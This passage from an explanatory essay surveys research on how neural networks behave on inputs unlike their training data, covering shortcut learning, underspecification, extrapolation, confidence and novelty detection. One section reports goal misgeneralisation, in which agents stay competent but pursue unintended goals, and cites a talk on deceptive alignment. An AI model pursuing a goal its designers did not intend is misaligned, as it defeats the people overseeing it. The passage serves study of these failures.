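Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derive the average error when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. They break the target into patterns φ_ρ, the *eigenfunctions* of the kernel under the training distribution, so that the target is Σ_ρ a_ρ φ_ρ(x). Each pattern has a strength η_ρ, its *eigenvalue*. Averaged over training sets of size P, the predictor is

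f*(x) = Σ_ρ [Pη_ρ / (Pη_ρ + κ)] a_ρ φ_ρ(x)

where κ is a positive number that depends on the penalty, the strengths and P. The fraction in brackets is how much of each pattern the predictor has learned. If κ/P is 0.01, a pattern of strength 0.1 is 91% learned and one of strength 0.001 is only 9% learned. The strengths depend on the kernel and the training inputs, so this formula is an exact statement of an implicit bias: strong patterns come first, whichever patterns the target happens to contain.

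The unlearned part of each pattern is v_ρ = κa_ρ / (Pη_ρ + κ). If the labels have no noise, the error under a shift is the ordinary error plus vᵀO′v, where v is the list of unlearned parts. The matrix O′ measures how the test distribution changes the size and overlap of the patterns, and is zero if the training and test distributions match. A shift raises the error if it moves the test inputs to places where the unlearned patterns are large, and lowers it if it moves them to places where those patterns are small or cancel out. In linear regression, the most helpful shift is to test only at the origin, where the target and the predictor are both 0.

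Canatar and colleagues checked this on 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They kept the training distribution fixed and searched for the test probabilities that minimized the predicted error, then for those that maximized it. The errors of trained networks with 2,000 units per layer closely followed the predictions, and the test distribution chosen for low error was easier than the training distribution. Both test distributions were new weightings of the same images, so no test input was novel.

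For directions that are absent from training, their linear version gives a starker result. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of several features, the training inputs vary only in some of them, and the test inputs vary in all of them with variance s². However many examples the predictor sees, an error remains of

s² × (the sum of the squared target weights on the missing features).

If the target in the two-weight example has a weight of 5 on x₂ and w₂ starts at 0, this error is 25s². Training on more examples of the form (x₁, 0) does not reduce it.

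Even so, leaving a direction out of the training inputs can be sensible. In one simulation, the target depended on 60 features, but mostly on the first 40. With fewer than 60 examples, training inputs that varied only in those 40 gave a lower error than inputs that varied in all 60, because the predictor had less to learn. With plenty of examples, inputs that varied in all 60 gave the lower error.

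The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous. Canatar and colleagues say the derivation describes neural networks only where they behave like kernel regression. Ordinary networks usually don't, because their internal measure of similarity changes as they train.

### Colour or shape?

Deep networks have no comparable formula, but experimenters can build a dataset that two rules fit equally well and see which one the network follows. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues did this with pictures of simple shapes in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021). In the training set, colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. For example, every triangle might be red and every square blue. They then tested the networks on the missing combinations, such as blue triangles.

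All three network designs relied mainly on colour. Their accuracy was near 100% when the experimenters scored the answers by colour. When the answers were scored by any other cue, two of the designs got a third of them right, as expected from guessing among three labels. The third design, a ResNet with 20 layers, also made some use of size, shape and orientation. The ranking of the cues hardly varied over ten random starting points. When the experimenters removed colour as a cue, the networks relied mainly on size.

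On photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. None of these cues fully explained their perfect accuracy on images like those in the training data, which suggests they also used some cue that the experimenters had not labelled.

Researchers call a cue like this a *shortcut* if it works on the training distribution and fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. Nothing in the training images marked shape as the intended rule, and the network learned position instead. Its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted the label.

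Shortcuts also appear in networks trained on ordinary photographs. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes tests with images that combine one object's outline with another's surface, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always named the cat. Networks trained on ImageNet showed a texture bias of 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on their design.

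Scimeca and colleagues use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something, to explain why networks favour colour and texture. Colour is a simple cue by this measure, and the settings that implement a colour rule fill far more of parameter space than those that implement a shape rule. The loss is also flatter around the colour settings.

Training searches over parameters, and one simple function may correspond to vastly more parameter settings than a complicated one. If so, counting the functions that fit the data tells us little about which one training is likely to produce. Even if most of those functions are wrong on novel inputs, it doesn't follow that a trained network probably will be too. Networks can still be biased toward the wrong function, as they were with the stars and moons.

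Another explanation is that gradient descent favors the function it learns fastest. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), networks preferred a low-level visual cue to a more abstract one when both were equally reliable, and the low-level cue also took fewer passes through the data to learn. When the experimenters made the low-level cue unreliable, the networks used the abstract cue as well, so the preference did not come from an inability to learn the abstract one.

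*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a simplified model in the kernel regime. The spurious feature grows faster than the core feature early in training if

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α reflects how regularly the spurious feature accompanies the label. A shortcut can therefore win the early race without being perfectly reliable, as long as it is strong enough. Once it has reduced the error on most examples, the core feature receives a weaker training signal.

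Sometimes a shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution, so a model that fits that distribution better would still use it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that reducing a regression model's reliance on a spurious feature can raise its error on test data from the training distribution.

### Equal on the test set, different under stress

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether two runs of the same training procedure agree on novel inputs, as they would if training always produced the simplest rule that fits the data. They call a procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

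Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two parameters: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. The forecast that gradient descent returned depended on the value of D at which it started.

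The image experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, trained with different random seeds but otherwise identically. They also used 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network that had already trained on about 300 million images. The BiT copies differed in random seed and in how their new starting weights were set. Each copy classified ordinary ImageNet photographs, corrupted versions of them, and photographs from ObjectNet, which show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

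| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the spread between copies of ResNet-50 was more than 20 times the spread on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor guide to its accuracy on corrupted ones. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. (On ordinary photographs of the classes that ObjectNet covers, they differed for 24.5%.)

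Still, most of the fall in accuracy was common to all 50 copies, whatever their seed. Pixelating the images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 percentage points on average, and the copies typically differed from that average by two or three points. D'Amour and colleagues separate underspecification from *structural* failures, in which the misleading feature helps prediction on the training distribution. They cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every well-trained copy would learn to use the ink, so comparing seeds would not reveal the problem. A bias towards simple features can also produce the same error in every copy, even when a better rule also fits the training data.

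Language models showed larger differences. The experimenters trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All the predictors did about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90 with human scores. They then measured how strongly each predictor associated professions with women, and compared that with the share of women in each profession in the United States. These correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who looked only at the similarity test would have had no reason to choose one predictor over another.

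Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test set. Two copies' predicted probabilities were almost equally reliable on images from the familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on images from the new one.

### Competent behaviour with an unintended goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* is a failure in which a system stays competent on inputs unlike its training data but behaves as though it had a different goal from the one its designers intended. The best-known early case is an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin, yet it learned to go to the end of the level. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the two goals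 coincided.

Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a system's goal misgeneralizes when the system is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but fails at it and behaves in a way consistent with some other task. The system counts as capable if a little tuning would be enough to make it do the intended task well. The definition doesn't require the system to have any internal desire or representation of a goal.

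One agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it had a partner that always knew the order. The experimenters then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent avoided the obstacles but followed the partner closely and was penalised repeatedly, even though its inputs included the penalties. It scored worse than if it had done nothing. When the experimenters instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Both are failures to generalise, but only the first is goal misgeneralisation.

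In another game, agents earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught them. Shields protected them from monsters but earned no points. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

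In the shield case, the short episodes contained some evidence against the wrong rule, because the agent got points for eating apples and never got points for a shield. The wrong rule still did well enough in training to persist.

Shah and colleagues also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "x + y − 3". Each example had two unknowns and showed the model asking for their values first. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. The ten examples were in the prompt, so gradient descent had not fitted the model to them. The same ambiguity can therefore arise when a trained model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

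These systems are now old and most of the tasks were small, so they show that the failure can happen but give little evidence of how often it happens in current systems. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a later study of reinforcement learning, measured the failure more systematically. It scored agents by the intended goal and by a stand-in goal that was never used in training. On levels that distinguished the two, the score for the stand-in goal tended to rise as the score for the intended goal fell, so the agents had kept their skills.

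### How predictable is the choice?

The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* frames the disagreement as one about *path dependence*. If path dependence is low, similar training runs end at essentially the same function, the simplest one that fits the data. If it is high, chance differences early in training lead to different functions, and predicting the result requires knowing how training unfolded. The speaker leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both plausible, and warns that researchers don't understand gradient descent's biases well.

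Some of the best evidence that the choice is predictable comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A predictor p has a fixed cost L(p), the number of bits needed to describe it, and an extra cost D(p) for each label that it predicts imperfectly. With N examples, the theory says that the network will choose the predictor with the lowest

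L(p) + N × D(p).

Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per label, while a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.1 extra bits per label. The colour rule uses fewer bits in total up to 2,500 examples, after which the shape rule uses fewer. On this account, a seemingly fixed preference for colour depends on the amount of data.

A test of the theory used handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below or above 5. Each digit also had a colour that often matched the label, and a watermark that revealed which of several sources the image came from. With few examples, networks relied on colour. With more, they switched to the digit's shape. When the watermarks were highly informative, still more data made the networks switch from shape to watermarks, which would fail on images from a new source. Across many variations, the predicted and actual dataset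 sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

That is an impressive result, but the theory needs a lot of information in advance. To estimate L(p), Marty and colleagues trained networks on versions of the data in which only one feature was informative, and measured how quickly they learned. So a "simple" rule is one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The method compares only rules that the experimenter has already listed. The theory also predicts a clean change at a switch, but the real networks mixed two features near it.

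*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) also reports regular behaviour, in networks that had to combine facts they had learned separately. The original facts left one of the rules for combining them ambiguous. After the experimenters added one fact that resolved the ambiguity, accuracy on the withheld combinations reached 77–100%, depending on the setting, compared with 3–11% for the same networks without that fact. The theory also predicted fairly accurately how long the improvement would take.

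In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on the other side. They trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The first accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, and the second also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The training data included no strings like "))((" and "())(", which satisfy the first rule but break the second.

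All 270 networks scored at least 99% on ordinary held-out strings. On the new strings, most followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule fairly consistently. Single-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the random seed. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and three-layer networks towards counting, which makes it hard to call either rule simpler for networks in general.

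A few single-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, classified the new strings by the first bracket alone. That rule would have misclassified half of the negative examples in training. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that later training suppressed it only on strings like those in the training data. If so, the course of training affected the outputs on novel inputs without detectably changing ordinary accuracy.

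The optimiser also affects which function is chosen. The talk cites *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later generalises, as evidence that different routes lead to the same solution. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) complicates that claim. It trained networks on addition with different *learning rules*, meaning the optimiser together with the method of assigning credit for errors to the weights. All the runs fit the training set, but the learning rule determined which ones later generalised to held-out pairs of numbers. Networks with the same data and starting weights developed different internal structure under different rules, much as gradient descent and Adam reach different solutions in the two-weight model.

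These results are compatible if the outcome is more predictable when one rule is much easier to learn than the other. Colour is so much easier to learn than shape that the seed hardly matters. For small Transformers, counting and nesting are close enough in difficulty that depth, weight decay or chance can determine which one is learned. This would also explain why the networks in the digit experiments blended features near a switch. The explanation is a conjecture, since no experiment has yet varied the gap in difficulty between two rules and measured how often different seeds disagree.

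A developer could inspect the finished network instead of predicting the choice before training. Li and colleagues looked at *attention heads*, the components that control which parts of the input a Transformer draws on. In some networks, a head picked out the positions where familiar strings broke the nesting condition, and those networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. But disabling one common type of these heads made the networks follow the rule more closely, so the heads were a sign that a network would follow the rule but not the cause.

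The method also worked in a second setting, where 79 Transformers turned English statements into questions. In both settings, the experimenters had designed the data and knew which rules to look for. With the photographs of faces, nobody could name all the cues the networks were using.

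## What do trained networks output as inputs move away from the training data?

Most of the novel inputs in the experiments above were similar to the training data, such as a blue triangle for a network trained on red ones. As inputs get less similar, the training examples constrain the output less and the design of the network matters more. For one common design, the output far from the training data is simple enough to work out on paper.

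### Straight lines beyond the last bend

A neural network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, its *activation function*. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For example, the unit ReLU(2x − 6) is zero up to x = 3 and a rising straight line after that. Adding up such units gives a chain of straight segments, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. A network has finitely many units, so its output follows a straight line beyond the last bend.

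Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, illustrate this with the target x², using training inputs between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so a ReLU network that fits it well continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. The line gives 27 at x = 6, where the target is 36, and 591 at x = 100, where the target is 10,000.

Counting bends shows only that the output becomes straight eventually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that after gradient descent it becomes straight almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. They proved a version of this for infinitely wide ReLU networks with two layers, trained on squared error. Start at the origin, go a distance t in any direction v, then go a little further, by h. As t grows,

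f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v h

where the slope β_v depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the actual slope and β_v shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

A ReLU network can match a target far from the data only if the target is nearly straight along each direction from the origin. In Xu and colleagues' tests, networks failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. They succeeded on linear targets and, with suitable settings, on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which bends only where an input is zero.

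Even a linear target requires training data on every side. The theorem for linear targets assumes that the training distribution includes inputs in all directions from the origin. When the experimenters held one input constant or restricted some inputs to negative values, the error outside the training range was much larger. Ordinary linear regression needs less data here because it cannot represent a bend.

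Rocha and colleagues give the example of a sawtooth with fifty teeth. A ReLU network can represent it exactly, but one trained on three of the teeth won't reproduce the other forty-seven.

Networks with other activation functions produce different shapes. Sigmoid units level off at both ends, and a sigmoid network trained on x² between −3 and 3 flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in Transformers. A single GELU unit rises on one side and flattens on the other, but a trained network usually contains units that rise in each direction, so its output grows on both sides. One such network returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the target is 40,000.

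Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that generated the data. This condition is reasonable for exact answers at any distance from the training data, but approximate answers at a moderate distance are often enough. *Into the danger zone* (2026), a mathematical study of extrapolation, notes that trained networks in scientific applications often do well much further from their data than pessimistic guarantees imply, and looks for assumptions about the target that would explain this.

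Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin(x) with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial. Between −π and π the two differ by at most about 0.007, which a little noise in the labels would hide. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the developer feeds the network sin(x) and cos(x) instead of x, the inputs π and 3π become identical, so a network that is right at one is right at the other. This works because the developer already knows that the target repeats. If the target were the polynomial, the same change would guarantee a large error.

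### Why confidence can rise with distance

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the *softmax* function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability is the network's *confidence*. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is scaled up.

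The proof uses the fact that when an input is multiplied by a growing number α, every class score is a straight line in α past the last bend. One class almost always has the largest slope, so its lead over the others grows without limit. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the confidence in that class approaches 100%. If two classes have scores of α and 0.9α, the confidence in the first is 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in the outer regions, and identical slopes are very unlikely in a trained network.

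Images can't be scaled up forever, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on images from other collections, on smoothed random noise, and on noise they had adjusted to raise the confidence. The table gives average confidence in per cent. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

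| Trained on | Its own test images | Another collection | Noise | Adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 65.4 (clothing) | 46.3 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 98.0 | 73.2 (CIFAR-10) | 72.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 80.0 (SVHN) | 82.5 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 57.0 (SVHN) | 61.4 | 100.0 |

Confidence fell on unadjusted novel images, the opposite of what the theorem predicts for scaled-up inputs. It was still far too high, since no CIFAR-10 class is a correct label for noise.

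The experimenters also brightened noise images until the networks were 99.9% confident. The median brightening factor was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the training set. When the experimenters clipped the pixels back to the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

### The drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, took the fall in confidence as a clue to a wider pattern. Their hypothesis is that, for networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images, the outputs tend to approach one particular constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is the *optimal constant solution*, the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

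f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f, yᵢ)

where y₁ to y_N are the training labels. The inputs do not appear in the formula.

Suppose a training set has three classes with shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and the loss is *cross-entropy*, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A constant output of (q₁, q₂, q₃) has an average loss of

−0.7 ln q₁ − 0.2 ln q₂ − 0.1 ln q₃

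and the three probabilities must sum to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one class to another can't reduce the loss, so 0.7/q₁, 0.2/q₂ and 0.1/q₃ must all be equal. That happens only when the probabilities equal the shares: 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average loss is then about 0.80. Equal probabilities would give about 1.10, and a confident (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) would give about 1.40.

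A network that reverts to this constant labels every unfamiliar input as the first class, with 70% confidence. So reverting to the constant doesn't always make a network's predictions cautious. With ten balanced classes, the network gives each class a probability of 10%, which expresses uncertainty. But if one training scan in ten thousand shows a tumour, the network predicts no tumour with 99.99% confidence.

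For squared error, the constant is the average training label. Kang and colleagues also used Gaussian negative log-likelihood, a loss for which the network outputs a mean and a variance. The constant is then the mean and variance of the training labels.

### How strong is the evidence?

The experiments covered eight training sets, each with one or more shifted test sets:

- CIFAR-10, tested on corrupted images
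- ImageNet, tested on sketches and artistic renditions
- OfficeHome, trained on product pictures and tested on photographs, clip art and other art
- two collections called BREEDS, one of living things and one of objects, tested on unfamiliar subclasses
- skin-lesion images, tested on patients from other countries
- UTKFace photographs labelled by age, tested with blur
- Amazon reviews, tested on other users

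The image networks were convolutional, and the network for the reviews was DistilBERT, a small Transformer. The experimenters used cross-entropy for classification, squared error for predicting rewards, and the Gaussian loss for the two datasets with continuous labels.

To measure how far each test set was from the training set, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart, using features from another network. The *OOD score* is the average probability the classifier gives that a test input comes from the test set. It is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly. Across the datasets, losses and architectures, the trained networks' outputs were generally closer to the constant on test sets with higher OOD scores.

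Under the Gaussian loss, the predicted variance increased as the shift grew, as it should if the output is approaching the constant. This rules out the explanation that networks just produce smaller numbers on unfamiliar inputs.

The measurements have some weaknesses. The OOD score can't exceed 1, so it can't rank two test sets if the classifier separates both perfectly from the training data. Kang and colleagues point out that a subset of the training data could get a high score only because it is easy to recognise, even though the network would do well on it. The distances are averages over test sets, so they could hide a minority of confident errors.

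The evidence for Transformers is limited to one small model on one dataset. To strengthen the shift, the experiment used only the shifted reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may itself have moved the outputs towards the constant.

Hein and colleagues' table also shows that the drift toward the optimal constant can be far from complete. For CIFAR-10, that constant has a confidence of 10%, but the network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 80% on house numbers. It was also less confident on CIFAR-100 photographs (76.4%), which resemble its training data, than on house numbers or noise, the reverse of the order expected if outputs drift toward the constant.

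### Small activations leave only the biases

Each layer multiplies the activations it receives by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b called *biases*, and applies the activation function. Training makes W respond strongly to the directions in which the training inputs vary. If a novel input produces activations in other directions, their product with W is small, so the biases determine most of the layer's output, and after several layers the activations may depend only slightly on the input.

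Suppose a two-class network's logit for the first class minus its logit for the second is 5x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.5. At the training input (1, 0), this difference is 5.5, which gives 99.6% confidence in the first class. At (0, 1), it is 0.6, which gives 65%, close to the 62% that the bias of 0.5 would give alone.

Kang and colleagues checked this mechanism on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images. As the shift grew, activations in the later layers shrank, and a smaller share of them lay in the directions that the weights amplified most. They also calculated that the network's output would be close to the optimal constant if the activations at a late layer were zero. They found the same trends in a larger ImageNet network.

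The theory covers deep ReLU networks without biases, trained by gradient flow to separate two classes. This training favours weight matrices that respond to very few directions, nearly a single one in wide and deep networks, so activations can easily fall outside those directions. If the network has a single bias, added at the output, training sets it according to the balance of labels among the examples that are hardest to separate. The bias approximates the optimal constant only if those examples have the same class proportions as the whole training set.

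Later work supports the claim about activations. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 had activations closer to zero on images of house numbers than on familiar images. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), a study of how networks forget earlier tasks, gives formal evidence that the activations of novel and familiar inputs end up at right angles to each other. Neither result shows that the remaining biases match the optimal constant.

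*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using kernels. In its account, training makes only weak or ambiguous corrections to a network's output on inputs unlike the training data. A network trained on handwritten digits did poorly on printed ones, even those fairly close to the handwriting it had seen.

### Inputs that don't drift

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In one, they altered digit images with a method that uses the network's gradients to make it make mistakes. These *adversarial* images were further from the training data than ordinary test images by the OOD score, but the outputs moved away from the constant and the activations grew. This is probably because the method pushes the activations into directions where the weights respond strongly. The adjusted noise in Hein and colleagues' table, which had a confidence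 of 100%, looks like another case.

The other exception came from image noise, not an adversary. Blurring a face moved the predicted age towards the constant, but adding scattered bright and dark pixels moved it away, towards old age. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An image can be very unlike the training data overall and still contain a lot of what the network responds to.

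*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect more cases like this. If every training image comes from one domain, such as medical scans, information about the domain does not help to predict the labels. The paper proves, for an idealised account of training, that the network discards this information. An image from another domain could then have large activations simply because it shares some class features with the scans. The proof concerns what information the network keeps and does not address the optimal constant, so it suggests a possible limit on the drift but does not directly refute it.

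### How can both results hold?

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two results by distinguishing between kinds of network. Softmax probabilities are bounded, many networks normalise their activations, and high-dimensional inputs can push activations to a point where little remains except the biases. None of these limits applies to a network that takes a few inputs and outputs an unrestricted number, so its output diverges.

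Part of this explanation is weak. Softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but it is equally compatible with 100% confidence, as Hein and colleagues proved. Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks with and without normalisation, so normalisation isn't necessary for the drift.

The direction in which the input moves probably matters more. In the two-class example, scaling the training input (1, 0) up to (10, 0) raises the lead from 5.5 to 50.5, while moving it to (0, 1) lowers the lead to 0.6. Both results can therefore be true of one network. For example, the ReLU networks in Kang and colleagues' theory have no biases, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the networks become more confident on scaled-up inputs, as Hein and colleagues' theorem requires. Kang and colleagues' theory avoids this by considering only inputs up to a fixed length. Pixel limits similarly bound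 images, but the brightened noise shows that networks can still be overconfident within those limits. If inputs had no limit, the lead would eventually exceed its value at the training input even in the weak direction, reaching 10.5 at (0, 100).

Normalisation matters when inputs can grow without limit. A *layer norm* subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so scaling up the activations doesn't change the result. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks, a single layer norm keeps the expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. For a broad class of networks without one, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit.

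Ziomek and colleagues' proof of the bound depends on how gradient descent trains such networks. They also show that some parameter settings with the lowest training loss have arbitrarily large outputs even with a layer norm, so reaching the lowest loss would not by itself guarantee the bound.

Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on small proteins, then used them to predict a structural measurement of larger ones. With a layer norm, the R² was about 0.60 on small proteins and 0.50 on large ones. Without one, it was 0.58 and 0.31. The networks with a layer norm did better, but the researchers acknowledge that their bounded output is wrong whenever the target continues to rise.

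### Making the constant a cautious answer

A developer who expects outputs to drift towards the constant can choose a training task for which the constant is a safe response. Kang and colleagues did this with a classifier that can abstain. The reward was +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward for each option, then chose the option with the highest prediction.

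With ten equally common classes, any fixed label is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

and the average reward for abstaining is 0. The optimal constant is therefore −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, and a network close to it will abstain. An ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy has no such fallback, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data.

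The experimenters compared the reward predictor with an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS collections. Both earned similar rewards on images like the training data. As the images became less like the training data, the reward predictor abstained more often while the classifier almost never did, so the reward predictor earned increasingly more than the classifier. It also came fairly close to an ideal policy that the experimenters had tuned on the shifted test data.

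The method depends on the class shares, because the constant reward for a class with share s is s − 4(1 − s), which is positive when s is above 80%. If 90% of the training images were cars, the constant for "car" would be 0.5, and a network that reverted to it would label every unfamiliar image a car. The method would also fail on inputs like the adversarial digits, which move outputs away from the constant.

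### What do large models change?

These experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Taken literally, the optimal constant for a language model would be the frequency of each word or word fragment in its training text, regardless of the prompt. A model that fell back on this constant in an unfamiliar game would ignore the situation when choosing its moves and would lose. Fine-tuning can change how a language model responds to unfamiliar questions.

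The best current models do much better than that. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test made of new, abstract, turn-based games. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by exploring. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, scores models on hidden games so that no one can memorise them.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game, and the Standard one carries forward notes that the model saves, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves more of the model's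 earlier reasoning.

This is good evidence against a general claim that trained networks fail on anything new. Anyone who argues that networks are helpless in unfamiliar situations because they extrapolate in straight lines or their activations become small has to explain it. One possible explanation is that the games are new as wholes but made of parts, such as grids, moves and goals, that the model's training covered well. The training data may have included similar games, even though it can't have included the hidden ones.

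The scores don't show that the models can match an arbitrary target, because the rules of these games are far from arbitrary. The designers built them from basic concepts that people share, such as objects, and people can work out every game unaided. In an arbitrary game, the correct button in each state would be as unpredictable as a randomly drawn label, so with five buttons, any player would get ten states in a row right about once in ten million attempts.

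The real games also provide evidence about their own rules, because after a few moves the model's input includes what happened when it pressed each button. The correct next move therefore depends partly on information the model already has. Two entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* use this explicitly. Retrodict records every frame and requires each proposed rule to account for the recorded history before the system makes another move. Tycho can build a working model of the game and test it against observations. It scored 100% on the public demonstration games, which are not the hidden ones.

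The gap between Astra's two scores fits this explanation. Both scores came from the same model, but one harness preserved more of the model's earlier work.

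## Can a network tell that an input is novel?

Wrong outputs on novel inputs do less harm if the system can recognise those inputs and pass them to a person. *Novelty detection* means deciding from a model's outputs or internal activations whether an input is unlike the training data.

*AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a project that needed to detect novel inputs. Counting the insects of each species in a stream shows which pollutants have been in the water. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (species or groups of related species), and a classifier trained on photographs of them reached about 90% accuracy. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and a net also picks up leaves and trash. The classifier has only 54 labels, so it counts anything outside those taxa as a member of one of them.

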